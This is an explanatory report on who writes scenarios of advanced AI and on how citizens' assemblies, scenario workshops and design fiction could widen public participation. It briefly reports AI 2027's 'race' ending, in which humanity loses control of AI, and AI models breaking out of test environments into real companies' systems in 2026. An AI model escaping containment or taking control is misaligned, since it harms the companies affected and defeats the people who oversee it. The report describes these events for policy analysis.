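# Public participation in scenarios of advanced AI: methods, evidence and effect on decisions

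## Who writes the scenarios of advanced AI today

A scenario is a detailed account of one way the future could go, and it need not be a prediction. Armed forces, oil companies and climate scientists have long used scenarios to test their plans against futures that may never happen. Since about 2024, researchers and company leaders have written a growing number of scenarios about advanced AI, meaning systems that match or surpass skilled people at most intellectual work. Some have reached very large audiences, and the vice-president of the United States has read one of them. Most of the people who write these scenarios build AI, used to build it, or study it for a living, while nearly everyone else takes part only as a reader.

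Foresight is the organised exploration of possible futures to inform present decisions. In participatory foresight, people who are neither experts nor officials help to build or judge the scenarios. They may do this in a citizens' assembly (a large group chosen by lot to study an issue and make recommendations), in a scenario workshop, or through design fiction, which involves creating objects and documents from an imagined future. Advocates of these methods want to reduce the influence that developers, the companies building the most capable models, have on how the public pictures the future of AI.

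### Three questions about the future

Disputes about AI futures often go wrong because the participants are answering different questions. Some ask what is likely, and their answers can be checked against later events. Some ask what is possible, which takes enough knowledge of technology and politics to rule some futures out, and enough imagination not to rule out too many. Others ask which future people would choose, what they would give up for it, and who would be worse off. A slowdown of AI development that the United States and China both verify might be unlikely but still possible and desirable.

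Experts have an obvious advantage in judging what is likely. Their advantage in judging what is possible is only partial, since an engineer may know what a chip can do without knowing what nurses or schoolteachers will put up with. When the question is what people want, experts can explain consequences, but their expertise seems to give them no further authority. The influential accounts of advanced AI differ a good deal in which of these questions they are meant to answer, and readers do not always notice.

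### The authors and their methods

Company leaders have the largest ready-made audience. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published the personal essays *The Intelligence Age* in 2024 and *The Gentle Singularity* in 2025. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published his own, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in 2024 and a darker companion, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in 2026. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes how the world might look if things go right, with AI compressing fifty to a hundred years of biological progress into five or ten. It mostly describes a future that Amodei wants and his company is trying to bring about, but it rests on a forecast of what is likely. Readers have no procedure to inspect, only his judgement and his comments on it.

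*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own research and races a Chinese rival towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Daniel Kokotajlo used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI; his four co-authors were a blogger, a leading competitive forecaster, the founder of an AI policy group and a Harvard computer science student. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. After finishing a "race" ending, in which humanity loses control, they wrote a more hopeful "slowdown" branch from roughly the same premises. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, role-playing games in which the players act as governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and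 in technical work. They said they aimed for predictive accuracy and that the text was "not a recommendation or exhortation".

A scenario that tells only the single most likely story can leave out public opposition. One reader wrote an alternative timeline in which a stock market crash, conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the whole process into the next decade. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Kokotajlo leads, replied that this could well happen. If three such shocks are independent and each has a 30% chance, the most likely story omits all of them, even though the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. An author who always chooses the most probable branch can therefore describe a future in which the public never delays AI, while believing that something probably will.

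The same caution applies to the title. When the authors published, 2027 was the single year they thought most likely for artificial general intelligence, but their median estimates, with half the probability on either side, were somewhat later. Kokotajlo has since moved the date back, as the Irish Examiner reported in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, but he largely stands by the underlying claim. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) puts the chance that companies will have automated AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%.

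There is good evidence that policymakers noticed *AI 2027*. By the AI Futures Project's own count, almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and team members gave talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo for the *New York Times* on 15 May in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Six days later, in Douthat's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025), the vice-president said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." Vance did not give the title, which may be why some reporters wrote only that he "appeared" to refer to *AI 2027*, though Axios' *First look* (2026) states without qualification that he read it. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had called the scenario "a work of fiction", noted in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*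 that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan reacted angrily when the scenario's date slipped.

Officials who read a scenario do not necessarily agree with it. When Douthat asked whether the US government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on. By September 2026 his position had hardened. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reports that he called the companies' own requests for regulation a "Trojan horse". According to *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (IANS, 2026), he dismissed fears of an AI takeover but warned that the strongest models already pose serious cybersecurity risks. President Trump went further and called recent concerns about AI risk a hoax (Global News, *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"*). The scenario reached the people in power, but it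 is much harder to find a decision they would have made differently without it.

In July 2026 most of the same team turned from prediction to advice. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends a future in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. On the scenario's website, the team calls it their "positive vision" and lists what informed it: conversations with experts at the leading American AI companies, experience at OpenAI, tabletop exercises and discussions with policymakers. The team consulted largely the same range of people as for its forecast, which is sensible for predicting AI development but narrow for deciding where humanity ought to go.

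The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, took a third approach, which was to describe what is possible. CFG's *The future of AI* contains five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings. The scenarios differ in whether AI that automates research brings rapid progress or progress levels off, and in whether one dominant actor controls development or several compete. CFG used a more elaborate procedure than this simple layout suggests, and has documented it in unusual detail.

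Staff began with 25 factors that could shape the path of AI and kept the nine that seemed most independent of one another. They treated each as a yes-or-no variable, such as whether AI agents can speed up the entire research process at least threefold, which gave 512 possible combinations. They then discarded combinations they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, such as an AI arms race without automated research. They grouped the rest into about ten storylines and revised these with the help of 20 outside experts. For this they invited people from universities, civil society and government, and deliberately left out anyone with a direct industry affiliation. They considered assigning probabilities to the scenarios but decided against it.

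Two of the staff's choices show how much the procedure depends on judgement. They dropped the combination in which powerful models are freely downloadable but not misused on a large scale, because they thought misuse was more relevant to policy, not because they thought the combination unlikely. They also left "public backlash", defined as more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress completely, out of the nine core variables. They classed it as an "upstream" factor, one that matters because it makes other things, such as a treaty, more probable. Protests do appear in the ending called Decentralised mayhem, where crowds gather in major capitals too late to change anything. Both choices are defensible ways to limit the number of stories, but a reader who runs a small software firm on free models, or who organises protests, might have sorted the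 variables differently.

The panel excluded industry but was not independent of the other scenario writers, since Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland both sat on it. CFG also based its scenario partly on an earlier one by Kokotajlo and used the computing forecasts from *AI 2027* as an upper bound for its own. Few people do this work and they naturally read each other, so the overlap is not improper, but agreement between two scenarios may not reflect independent opinions.

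### How a vision gains force

Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the central concept in the study of such visions, the sociotechnical imaginary, in a 2009 comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. A sociotechnical imaginary is a widely shared vision of a desirable future, reached through technology, that institutions act on. One person's vision becomes an imaginary only when ministries, companies and courts begin to act on it. American institutions treated nuclear power as a danger that a responsible state had to contain, while South Korean institutions treated it as a means of national development. The two countries' policies and public arguments differed even though their reactors were similar.

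The sociology of expectations, a neighbouring field that Harro van Lente, Nik Brown and others developed, also helps explain how expectations about a technology shape its development. Promises about a technology help researchers and firms raise resources. Once funders accept a promise, it becomes a requirement that people must deliver, competitors must match and officials must prepare for. Scholars in the field often cite Moore's law, the expectation that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. Chip makers used it as a schedule, and it came true partly because so many firms planned around it.

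This literature points to four ways a vision gains influence. It attracts money, sets the policy agenda, defines who counts as an expert, and makes alternatives look unrealistic. AI offers an example of each, though none proves as much as it first seems to.

In 2025 the AI Futures Project observed that Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only goal is the one in its name, was valued at $30 billion without ever having made a product. Its investors are paying for a vision of the future, but also for the founders, who include Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist. Nobody can tell from the price how much was for the vision and how much for the people.

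The vocabulary of AI scenarios has reached the policy agenda. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports an order of 29 September 2026 on a subject that, until recently, concerned mainly specialists and science fiction writers. Days later, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) described a new group under the director of national intelligence that includes the vice-president and the treasury secretary. Outside government, the Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* presents automated AI research, which drives the plot of *AI 2027*, as a reason for Congress to act. A strong rival explanation for all of this is that AI models broke out of their test environments and into real companies' systems in the summer of 2026. *As AI models break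 free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) traces official activity in August to these events. Scenario writers may have given officials words for what was happening, but officials would have had to respond to the break-ins anyway.

Tucker's article also bears on who counts as an expert. It reports that the White House was working out undisclosed safety measures with the AI companies themselves, while lawmakers complained of an "ad-hoc" strategy. The clearer case is Kokotajlo, a scenario author who testified as an expert witness before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. He recommended more transparency and a shift of computing power away from automating AI research. The scenario surely helped him get the seat, but he introduced himself first as a former OpenAI forecaster who had resigned over the company's conduct, and the press had written about that resignation a year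 before *AI 2027* appeared.

The last route is the hardest to document, since it concerns proposals that people stop taking seriously. Vance's answer to Douthat is the best available example. If AI development is seen as a race with China, a pause looks like a way to lose rather than a safety measure. Truthdig's opinion article *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) applies this point to the whole administration, arguing that officials who treat American primacy in technology as a matter of national security can oppose any slowing as strategically dangerous. *What Kind of World Is AI Building?*, by de Kleijn and Fourmont-Fingal, argues more broadly that the assumption that AI is inevitable makes its social implications hard to discuss. But rivalry with China dominated American technology policy well before anyone wrote *AI 2027*, so the scenario can at most have reinforced it.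 The idea of slowing down has also survived. *AI 2040* is a detailed plan for doing so, and Kokotajlo told the Senate that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all agree on the need to "pace the frontier".

In each of these four cases, a vision came first and money, attention or policy followed. None of them shows that the vision was the cause, because none allows a comparison between similar investors or officials who did and did not adopt it. The theory describes a plausible mechanism, but for AI the evidence so far is anecdotal.

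Ed Finn, who directs the Center for Science and the Imagination at Arizona State University, argues in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that stories about AI also shape what it becomes because developers train language models on them, among much else. Stories could not influence nuclear power or transistors in this way. Finn points out that models take on different roles in response to narrative cues, and that Anthropic has begun training some models on speculative stories in which AI assistants give sound advice in ethically ambiguous situations. If Finn is right, who writes the stories matters even when no official reads them.

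His evidence better supports a weaker claim, that a developer who deliberately selects stories and trains a model on them may well change how it behaves. That does not mean that one scenario among trillions of words of training text has a noticeable effect. The AI Futures Project, whose members have an obvious interest in the answer, published a 2025 post titled "We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy". Researchers could settle much of this by training models with and without such stories and comparing them.

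### Should more people write them?

The case for having more people write scenarios starts from the fact that advanced AI would change the working lives and safety of people who had no part in imagining it. They are the best available source on what they want. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, treats authorship as a question of power. In a talk transcribed in *The Edge Dialogues with Dr. Alondra Nelson* (Hendrix and Tucker, 2026), she asks who gets to build futures, and reads the manifesto of the venture capital firm Founders Fund as a lament for nuclear-powered cars and commercial space flights that never came. The choice of those losses reflects someone's judgement about which futures mattered.

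Anthropic, itself an AI developer, concedes in *What 81,000 people* that public conversation largely lacks a vision of "AI going well" that starts from the concrete aspirations of people around the world. In a survey of 51,993 Americans that Anthropic commissioned in late 2025, only 15% trusted AI companies to make key decisions about the technology, according to the Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer*.

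A second argument, which does not depend on anyone's rights, is that people outside the field know things about what is possible that the usual authors do not. They know how a hospital ward absorbs a new tool, which rules employees quietly ignore, and what would bring a town out to protest. Such knowledge might be missing from the treatment of public resistance in *AI 2027* and in CFG's scenarios. Consulting more sociologists could supply some of it, so this argument alone does not require citizens chosen by lot.

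One worry about public participation is competence. Much of a good AI scenario consists of estimates of computing power, research speed and military advantage, and a weekend of briefings will not equip anyone to make them. Participation is also slow. CFG's staff needed about eight months working with experts alone, and had to rewrite endings as new Chinese models appeared. A text that must satisfy a hundred people may lose the concrete detail that makes a scenario useful, and the organisers who choose the briefings can steer a group without meaning to. Outsiders are also already free to write their own scenarios, and Kokotajlo's team offered prizes for rival ones. But an open contest draws people who already have the time, confidence and interest, a bias that choosing participants by lottery is meant to correct.

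*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey published in October 2026, adds to the worry about competence. It put mostly the same questions to US adults and to staff at Anthropic. Among the adults, 39% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of the staff. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. A summary on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that the survey covered 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff. It also reports that Anthropic's economic model projected median US economic growth in 2030 of 5.4% from the public's answers and 17.1% from the staff's.

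The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do today. They also connected their own jobs to the wider economy in much the same way, since in both groups the people who expected AI to take over more of their work expected higher unemployment. Sacher and colleagues attribute the disagreement to beliefs about what AI will be able to do, rather than beliefs about how its capabilities affect jobs. This is mildly encouraging for participatory foresight, because it suggests that members of the public who start from the experts' assumptions about capability might reason about the consequences much as insiders do. However, a survey of separate individuals cannot show that they would, and Anthropic's staff are not a neutral standard, since they chose to work there and profit from its success.

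The survey results also cannot show which group is right about 2030. Past forecasts by people close to the industry are only a rough guide. Kokotajlo's August 2021 scenario, written more than a year before ChatGPT, got many things wrong but correctly predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, according to him and his colleagues. He has already had to push back the date in *AI 2027*.

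AI developers' staff expect faster progress than the public does, and this gap matters when the public helps write forecasts. If the staff are closer to the truth, a citizens' panel that starts from the average citizen's expectations will plan for slower change than actually occurs. But developers also influence the outcomes they predict. An executive's forecast of next year's revenue is partly a plan if the executive then spends billions to reach it.

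Accurate forecasts help people decide what to ask for. People who believe that AI will barely change their work by 2030 will not ask for protection against losing it, and if they are mistaken, they will have asked for the wrong things. Good forecasts therefore belong in the briefing papers of any participatory exercise, but they cannot determine its conclusions. Even if Anthropic's staff are right about every capability in the survey, a society would still have to decide whether to use those capabilities as fast as it can, how to divide the gains, and which kinds of work to keep for people, and accurate forecasters should have the same say in those decisions as everyone else.

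## How citizens' assemblies, scenario workshops and design fiction work

Giving everyone an equal say takes organising, which gives the organisers influence. Someone has to write the question, choose the experts and decide which futures to discuss, and each choice can narrow the answers before any participant has expressed an opinion. Citizens' assemblies, scenario workshops and design fiction differ in who makes these choices.

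### Setting up a citizens' assembly

Researchers use the term "mini-publics" for citizens' assemblies and smaller groups also chosen by lottery. A commissioning body, usually a public authority, orders and pays for an assembly and receives its recommendations. DemocracyNext's *Before the assembly*, part of a guide for organisers, allows at least two months to secure the authority's commitment and design the process, and about two more to run the lottery. Under the guide, the authority should also promise publicly to respond to the recommendations or act on them.

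The body that commissions a citizens' assembly controls its mandate, and that body's powers limit what the assembly can achieve. Six House of Commons committees commissioned Climate Assembly UK, the 2020 assembly that produced *The path to net zero*. These committees can question ministers and press the government, but they do not set climate policy, so they could not carry out the assembly's advice themselves.

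The commissioning body usually has the most say over the question too. DemocracyNext's *Checklist for choosing and wording the Assembly question* (2023) warns against yes-or-no questions, double questions and questions that promote a solution. A question can pass all these tests and still settle a good deal in advance. The British committees asked how the country should reach net zero emissions by 2050, which left only the means open. This was reasonable because Parliament had already written the target into law. In an assembly on AI, "How should the country prepare for superintelligence?" would be much harder to justify, because it assumes that superintelligence is coming and that preparing for it is the only response. "What conditions, if any, should a company meet before it trains a more capable model?" leaves more for the assembly to decide.

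A separate organisation, the operator, then designs and runs the meetings at arm's length from the authority. But in DemocracyNext's model, the authority's representatives sit on the project team, which appoints the experts who prepare the evidence. The authority can therefore influence the briefing even though it doesn't run the meetings. The guide recommends an outside oversight group, such as a university, to keep the process independent.

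### Choosing the members by lot

Selection by lot, or sortition, has two stages. The organisers invite a large random sample of the population, then draw members at random from those who volunteer, using quotas to make the group resemble the population.

Suppose a government invites 10,000 adults to an assembly on AI, and 400 volunteer for 100 seats. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) puts the usual response rate between 2% and 5%, so 4% would be ordinary. However, the 400 volunteers will not resemble the country. *Diversity, inclusion and intersectionality* (Gill and Lord) examined two British lotteries and found that highly educated people were about twice as common among the volunteers as in the population, while people with the lowest qualifications were less than half as common.

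Suppose, then, that 30% of adults have a degree but 60% of the volunteers do.

| | Invited | Volunteers | Seats in a plain draw | Seats with a quota | Volunteer's chance of a seat with the quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 3,000 | 240 | 60 | 30 | 12.5% |
| Non-graduates | 7,000 | 160 | 40 | 70 | 43.75% |

With the quota, a volunteer without a degree is 3.5 times as likely to get a seat as a volunteer with one. This offsets graduates' greater willingness to volunteer, so both groups have the same 1% chance of a seat when they are invited. Seats go to 30 of the 3,000 invited graduates and 70 of the 7,000 invited non-graduates.

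Real assemblies set quotas for several traits at once, and finding 100 people who satisfy all of them is hard enough to need software. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) starts from the simplest method to explain, which is to draw 100 names at random and repeat until a panel meets every quota. Because this could take far too long, the paper's program counts the valid panels more efficiently and picks one at random, with each equally likely. It worked on 78 of the 86 real selection problems tested.

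Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, showed that a widely used selection program gave some volunteers almost no chance of being chosen, because their combination of traits made the quotas hard to fill. The paper's replacement algorithm raises the lowest chances as far as the quotas allow. Organisers still have to decide which traits should have quotas, and for an assembly on AI this may be their most important decision about the membership.

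The education quota does not balance opinions of AI within the assembly. Suppose that 40% of adults are keen on AI and 60% are wary of it, among graduates and non-graduates alike, but keen people volunteer more readily and make up 70% of the volunteers in both groups. If 30 of the 100 seats are reserved for graduates, the assembly will have 21 keen graduates and 49 keen non-graduates. It will have the right number of graduates, but 70 keen members where 40 would be proportionate.

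The skew could also run the other way, if worried people are more willing to give up their weekends. There is some reason to expect a skew in one direction or the other. For EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), organisers at a technical university in Lausanne wrote to 7,000 people in French-speaking Switzerland. 734 answered a questionnaire, 177 were willing to attend, and 40 took part. The organisers suspected that the technical subject had put off people who did not feel familiar with it. They corrected for education, which reduced the share of people with a university-level education from 49.2% of the volunteers to 37.5% of the members. They also set targets for age, sex and political position, but not for opinions of AI, although they had asked about those opinions in the questionnaire.

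An experiment on climate change suggests that quotas on other traits do not indirectly balance opinions. In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) treated 1,151 British survey respondents as volunteers and drew panels from them with standard software. Panels with demographic quotas matched the respondents' spread of concern about climate change no better than purely random panels did. Adding a quota for party hardly helped, but a quota on climate concern itself did. Opinions of AI might follow age or education more closely than opinions of climate change do, but organisers should check that before relying on it.

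The same researchers asked people which of two imaginary members would represent them better. When the profiles showed both party and climate concern, party mattered most and climate concern came second, ahead of every demographic trait. The public may therefore see a panel as unrepresentative if its members match the population in age but not in opinion, even if its discussions are excellent.

Adding a quota of 40 keen and 60 wary members to the invented assembly restores the balance, but it makes the chances of selection very unequal and leaves few replacements. Only 48 of the 400 volunteers are wary non-graduates, and a panel with the right mix of keen and wary members in each education group needs 42 of them. Each therefore has an 87.5% chance of a seat, compared with about 7% for a keen graduate. Only six wary non-graduates are left as replacements, so if seven drop out, the operator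 can't replace them all.

Separate quotas for education and opinion do not guarantee a representative mix of opinions among the graduates. An assembly in which all 30 graduates were wary could still meet both quotas. If software gave every panel that met both quotas an equal chance of selection, the most likely number of wary graduates would be 22, where 18 would be proportionate. Gill and Lord call this kind of selection "blind to intersections". Organisers can set a quota for the combination of education and opinion, but every extra quota makes a valid panel harder to find.

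Quotas also cannot seat people who never volunteered. Climate Assembly UK set a quota for concern about climate change, but Flanigan and Gupta's team counted only four people among its 1,715 volunteers who were "not at all concerned", when that group's proportionate share was 6.5 seats. The assembly ended up with three, and took extra members from the "not very concerned". *Details of jury recruitment*, an account of a smaller British panel, reports no unconcerned volunteers. The remedy is to send many more letters at the start, which costs money and only works if the organisers foresee the problem.

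An attitude quota also needs a reliable figure for the whole population. The organisers of a 2017 British assembly on Brexit could use the referendum result, 52% to 48%. Nobody has held a referendum on AI, so organisers would have to rely on surveys, and opinions may shift between the survey and the first meeting. Surveys can probably support a quota on only one broad question, about whether people feel more hopeful or more worried, but that still seems better than leaving the balance of opinion to chance.

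### From evidence to recommendations

Members first receive an information kit (DemocracyNext suggests 50 to 200 pages) and then question experts and campaigners. The group that prepares the evidence has the most control at this stage, since people rarely ask about an option they have never heard of. Members gain some control if they can call their own witnesses. This works best when the organisers leave time for it, because a member may not notice until the second weekend that nobody has spoken for, say, people who want AI development to stop.

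The members then discuss the evidence in small groups, each with a facilitator who makes sure everyone speaks and often decides what goes on the flip chart. *How do I setup a citizens' assembly?*, by the British participation charity Involve, sets a minimum of 30 hours in total and a maximum of nine members per facilitator. Climate Assembly UK constantly changed its seating plan so that members would meet people unlike themselves. It also split them into three groups to study transport, home heating, and food and shopping, so only about a third of the members heard the detailed evidence on each subject.

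Drafts go back and forth between small groups and the full assembly. DemocracyNext's *during the assembly* recommends asking the commissioning body to comment on the drafts' clarity, while members decide the final wording. This is useful because an official may spot that a proposal is already law, but it also gives the authority a chance to soften a recommendation before the public sees it. Publishing the drafts with the final text would let outsiders judge whether that had happened.

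Finally, the members vote on each recommendation, and the guide sets the threshold for passing at 75% to 80% support. In an assembly of 100 with a 75% threshold, 26 people can block any recommendation. A high threshold does not make up for a skewed lottery. A proposal that every wary member supports needs 15 votes from keen members in the balanced assembly above, and 45 in the one without an attitude quota.

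Once the assembly members hand over their report, the commissioning body decides what to do with their recommendations. DemocracyNext's *After the Assembly* calls for a public response that gives reasons for every refusal, a progress report after three months, and another every six months after that. These steps don't oblige the authority to accept any recommendation, but they create a record that makes it harder to drop one unnoticed.

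### Building worlds in a scenario workshop

An assembly works towards agreement on one set of recommendations. In a scenario workshop, participants build, compare or criticise several futures and derive actions from them. *Public participation in futuring* (Barendregt, Bendor and van Eekelen, 2024) reviewed 85 papers on futures exercises that involved the public. In 54 of them, the organisers sought out particular groups, such as young people or local residents. They used a representative sample in only ten. Workshops therefore provide much weaker evidence than assemblies of what the public as a whole wants.

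The most familiar way to build scenarios uses two axes. RIVM, the Dutch national institute for public health and the environment, describes the usual steps: listing the forces that drive change, ranking them by importance and uncertainty, and choosing what will distinguish the scenarios. A force that is important but nearly certain, such as an ageing population, belongs in every scenario. Two important, uncertain forces become the axes, and the four combinations of their extremes become the four scenarios.

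Suppose a regional hospital authority must decide by the end of 2026 whether to sign a ten-year contract with a single supplier of AI for patient records, triage and staff rotas. It invites 25 nurses, patients, managers, technicians and officials to a workshop. The organisers have chosen two axes: how fast AI capabilities grow, and how broadly people share control over the systems. The control axis runs from a handful of companies deciding what AI may do to hospitals, towns and professional bodies running their own systems, which they can change.

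| World in 2036 | Capability growth | Control | What patients find | How the ten-year contract has turned out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Utility | Slow | Narrow | Reliable booking and note-taking, the same in every hospital | It works, but the price rises every year |
| The Allotments | Slow | Broad | Uneven local tools, some of them excellent | The authority pays for things its neighbours make for themselves |
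| Head Office | Fast | Narrow | Superb diagnosis, but nobody on the ward can explain a refused scan | The authority has no practical way to leave |
| The Bazaar | Fast | Broad | Dozens of powerful systems, and frequent security failures | The supplier handles security, but the system is out of date |

Participants then test other policies in each world. If the authority builds its own system, it does well in the Allotments, falls far behind in Head Office and takes on serious security risks in the Bazaar. A shorter contract that lets the authority leave and take the records with it costs more at first but is tolerable in every world. Planners call such a policy robust, though it is robust only against the futures the group imagined. The exercise also does not show how likely each world is.

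Most planners use the four worlds to prepare for what might happen. Backcasting starts with a future that people want and works backwards to the steps that would lead to it. The energy researcher John Robinson named the method in 1982, as an alternative to forecasts that extended existing trends in energy use. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "normative" for scenarios of this kind, which show how to reach a specific target.

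Suppose the hospital group likes the Bazaar's variety but not its failures. It decides that by 2036 any hospital should be able to replace its AI supplier within three months, and any clinician should be able to overrule the system. That requires two suppliers to be working with the same patient records by 2033. Hospitals will not take that risk unless one of them has completed a trial switch by 2030, with its own staff who know how to test a new system. The trial requires records in an open format by 2028, and the supplier has no reason to provide one unless the contract includes it. So in 2026 the authority should sign only if the contract includes an open format, a right to test the system and a chance to leave in 2030. If the supplier refuses, the authority can extend its present arrangements for a year and look for another supplier.

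Participants can be wrong about any of the causes and effects in such a chain. In Head Office, for example, there is no second supplier to switch to. A careful group would test the chain in the other worlds, note where it fails, and ask what the authority could do about it, perhaps by buying jointly with other regions to keep a rival supplier in business.

### Who chooses the axes

The hospital's organisers chose the axes before anyone arrived. This has a respectable precedent in a 1992 project on sustainable housing by the Danish Board of Technology, a public body that developed the scenario workshop for use with citizens. *Scenario workshops and urban planning in Denmark* (Andersen and Jæger, 2001) describes the project; Andersen worked for the Board. The project's organisers wrote four accounts of a family's day in 2010. One axis was whether public authorities or individuals in a market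 would act, and the other was whether change would come mainly from new technology or new habits. In one account, Knud Hansen phones his kitchen on his way home so that the freezer will pass a ready-made eco-meal to the microwave.

The participants criticised all four of these worlds from their own experience and combined the parts they liked with ideas of their own into a new vision, so they did not have to choose one world. They then wrote an action plan that dealt with obstacles and set out who should do what. Citizens, officials, businesses and experts each met first with their counterparts from other towns, and later with all the participants from their own town. This process gave the participants considerable control over the results. But all four worlds met Denmark's official environmental targets for 2010, and the organisers had picked towns that already had good experience with green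 building, so the process offered little support to someone who thought the targets were wrong or too expensive.

If the hospital's nurses and patients chose the axes, they might care less about the speed of AI progress than about whether a named clinician or nobody in particular answers for a mistake. Their second axis might be whether the time AI saves goes to patients or to staff cuts. In one of the resulting worlds, the hospital has an excellent system and a choice of suppliers, but half as many nurses as before and no one to complain to. The right to leave the contract, the best idea to come out of the organisers' axes, would not prevent this. The same 25 people would therefore ask for different clauses in the same contract, one naming a responsible clinician and another committing the authority to minimum staffing.

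A 2003 workshop used another way to hand over this control. According to *The Danish Scenario Workshop Report*, its 22 participants came from universities, student bodies and civil society organisations, and each of five interest groups wrote a positive and a negative scenario instead of receiving them. This lets each group define success and failure in its own terms, but makes the results harder to compare than four worlds on common axes.

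Participants can choose badly by picking two forces that move together, which makes two of the four worlds hard to believe, or by leaving out the speed of AI progress because it is not visible from a hospital ward. Involve's *future workshop* lists the related problem that people can become absorbed in one aspect of a subject, such as the technology, and neglect its social and political effects. A reasonable compromise is for experts to present a long list of forces with the evidence on each, and for participants to add to the list, rank it and choose the axes. The organisers should also record what the group rejected.

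### Making an object from the future

Design fiction gives people something more concrete than a diagram to react to. Bruce Sterling, an American science fiction writer, used the phrase in his 2005 book *Shaping Things*. Julian Bleecker, an engineer and designer, developed the idea into a way of working in a 2009 essay. He drew on David Kirby's idea of the "diegetic prototype", a device that works within a film's story and shows the audience what living with it might be like. Anthony Dunne and Fiona Raby came to similar work from product design. In the 1990s they began making objects that question the assumptions behind ordinary products, which they called critical design. Their 2013 book *Speculative Everything* did much to spread the wider practice of speculative design.

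The maker usually starts with one change and looks for an everyday object that would exist after it. Dull objects such as forms and bills work well because they show a technology after the excitement has worn off. The maker then has to settle details that a scenario can leave vague, such as who sends the bill and what happens if nobody pays.

In DDC's *Four Alternative Futures* (2022), from a Danish design centre's toolkit, participants in two workshops constructed four futures from archetypes by the futurist Jim Dator. One of the futures opens like the sign-in page of an online service. Readers must sign in with their ID and choose a subscription before they can continue. Premium users will see wonders that they will not believe with their "optimized bionic eye implants", while users on the basic plan will have to wait, settle for less or do without. The text then describes a society that,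 according to the statistics, has never been wealthier.

The page raises inequality without arguing about it, by making the reader a customer who has to pick a plan. Most people will know which one they could afford. The cheerful tone makes the offer seem normal, which is more unsettling than a warning would be. But the page does not explain how implants came to depend on a subscription or whether anyone tried to stop it, so readers may come away with a strong feeling about this future but no idea how to avoid it.

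For the hospital workshop, a designer could write a letter from Head Office, dated March 2036, telling a patient that the system has moved her hip operation from May to October. She may accept the new date or ask a doctor to review the decision. If she asks for a review, she loses her place on the waiting list until the review is complete. The supplier's logo appears above the hospital's.

The designer decides almost everything about such an object and the audience can only respond, so it matters who the audience is and what the organisers do with its responses. In 2014, the design researchers Luiza Prado and Pedro Oliveira complained that much speculative design came from comfortable Europeans and presented things that poorer people already lived with as distant nightmares. Showing the letter to patients who have spent years on waiting lists would be a fair test of that complaint.

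A careful organiser starts by saying that the letter is invented, then asks people to write down what they would do before anyone speaks, so that the first confident speaker doesn't set the tone. It also helps to make two versions of the letter. If half the group reads one in which the patient keeps her place during the review, the organiser can learn whether people object to the machine's decision or to the penalty for questioning it. If an artefact is shown in an exhibition and no one takes notes, decision-makers get nothing they can use.

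### Comparing and combining the methods

| | Citizens' assembly | Scenario workshop | Design fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Recommendations with recorded votes | Contrasting worlds, policy tests and an action plan | An artefact, and a record of responses if someone keeps one |
| Participants | Usually 50 to 200, by lot with quotas | 20 to 25 in the Danish model, by role or interest | One maker or a small team, with an audience of any size |
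| Time | At least four days of meetings, after about four months of preparation | Typically two days, plus time to write the scenarios | No fixed length |
| Typical cost | Involve budgets £66,000 to £107,500 for 50 people and 32 hours; DemocracyNext gives a range from $47,500 to several million euros | No standard figure | No standard figure; a letter is cheap, a film or working prototype is not |
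| Strongest control | The commissioning body, over the mandate and response | Whoever chooses the axes or writes the worlds | The maker |
| Route to a decision-maker | A formal report to the body that commissioned it | Officials who take part, or an action plan sent to them | None built in |

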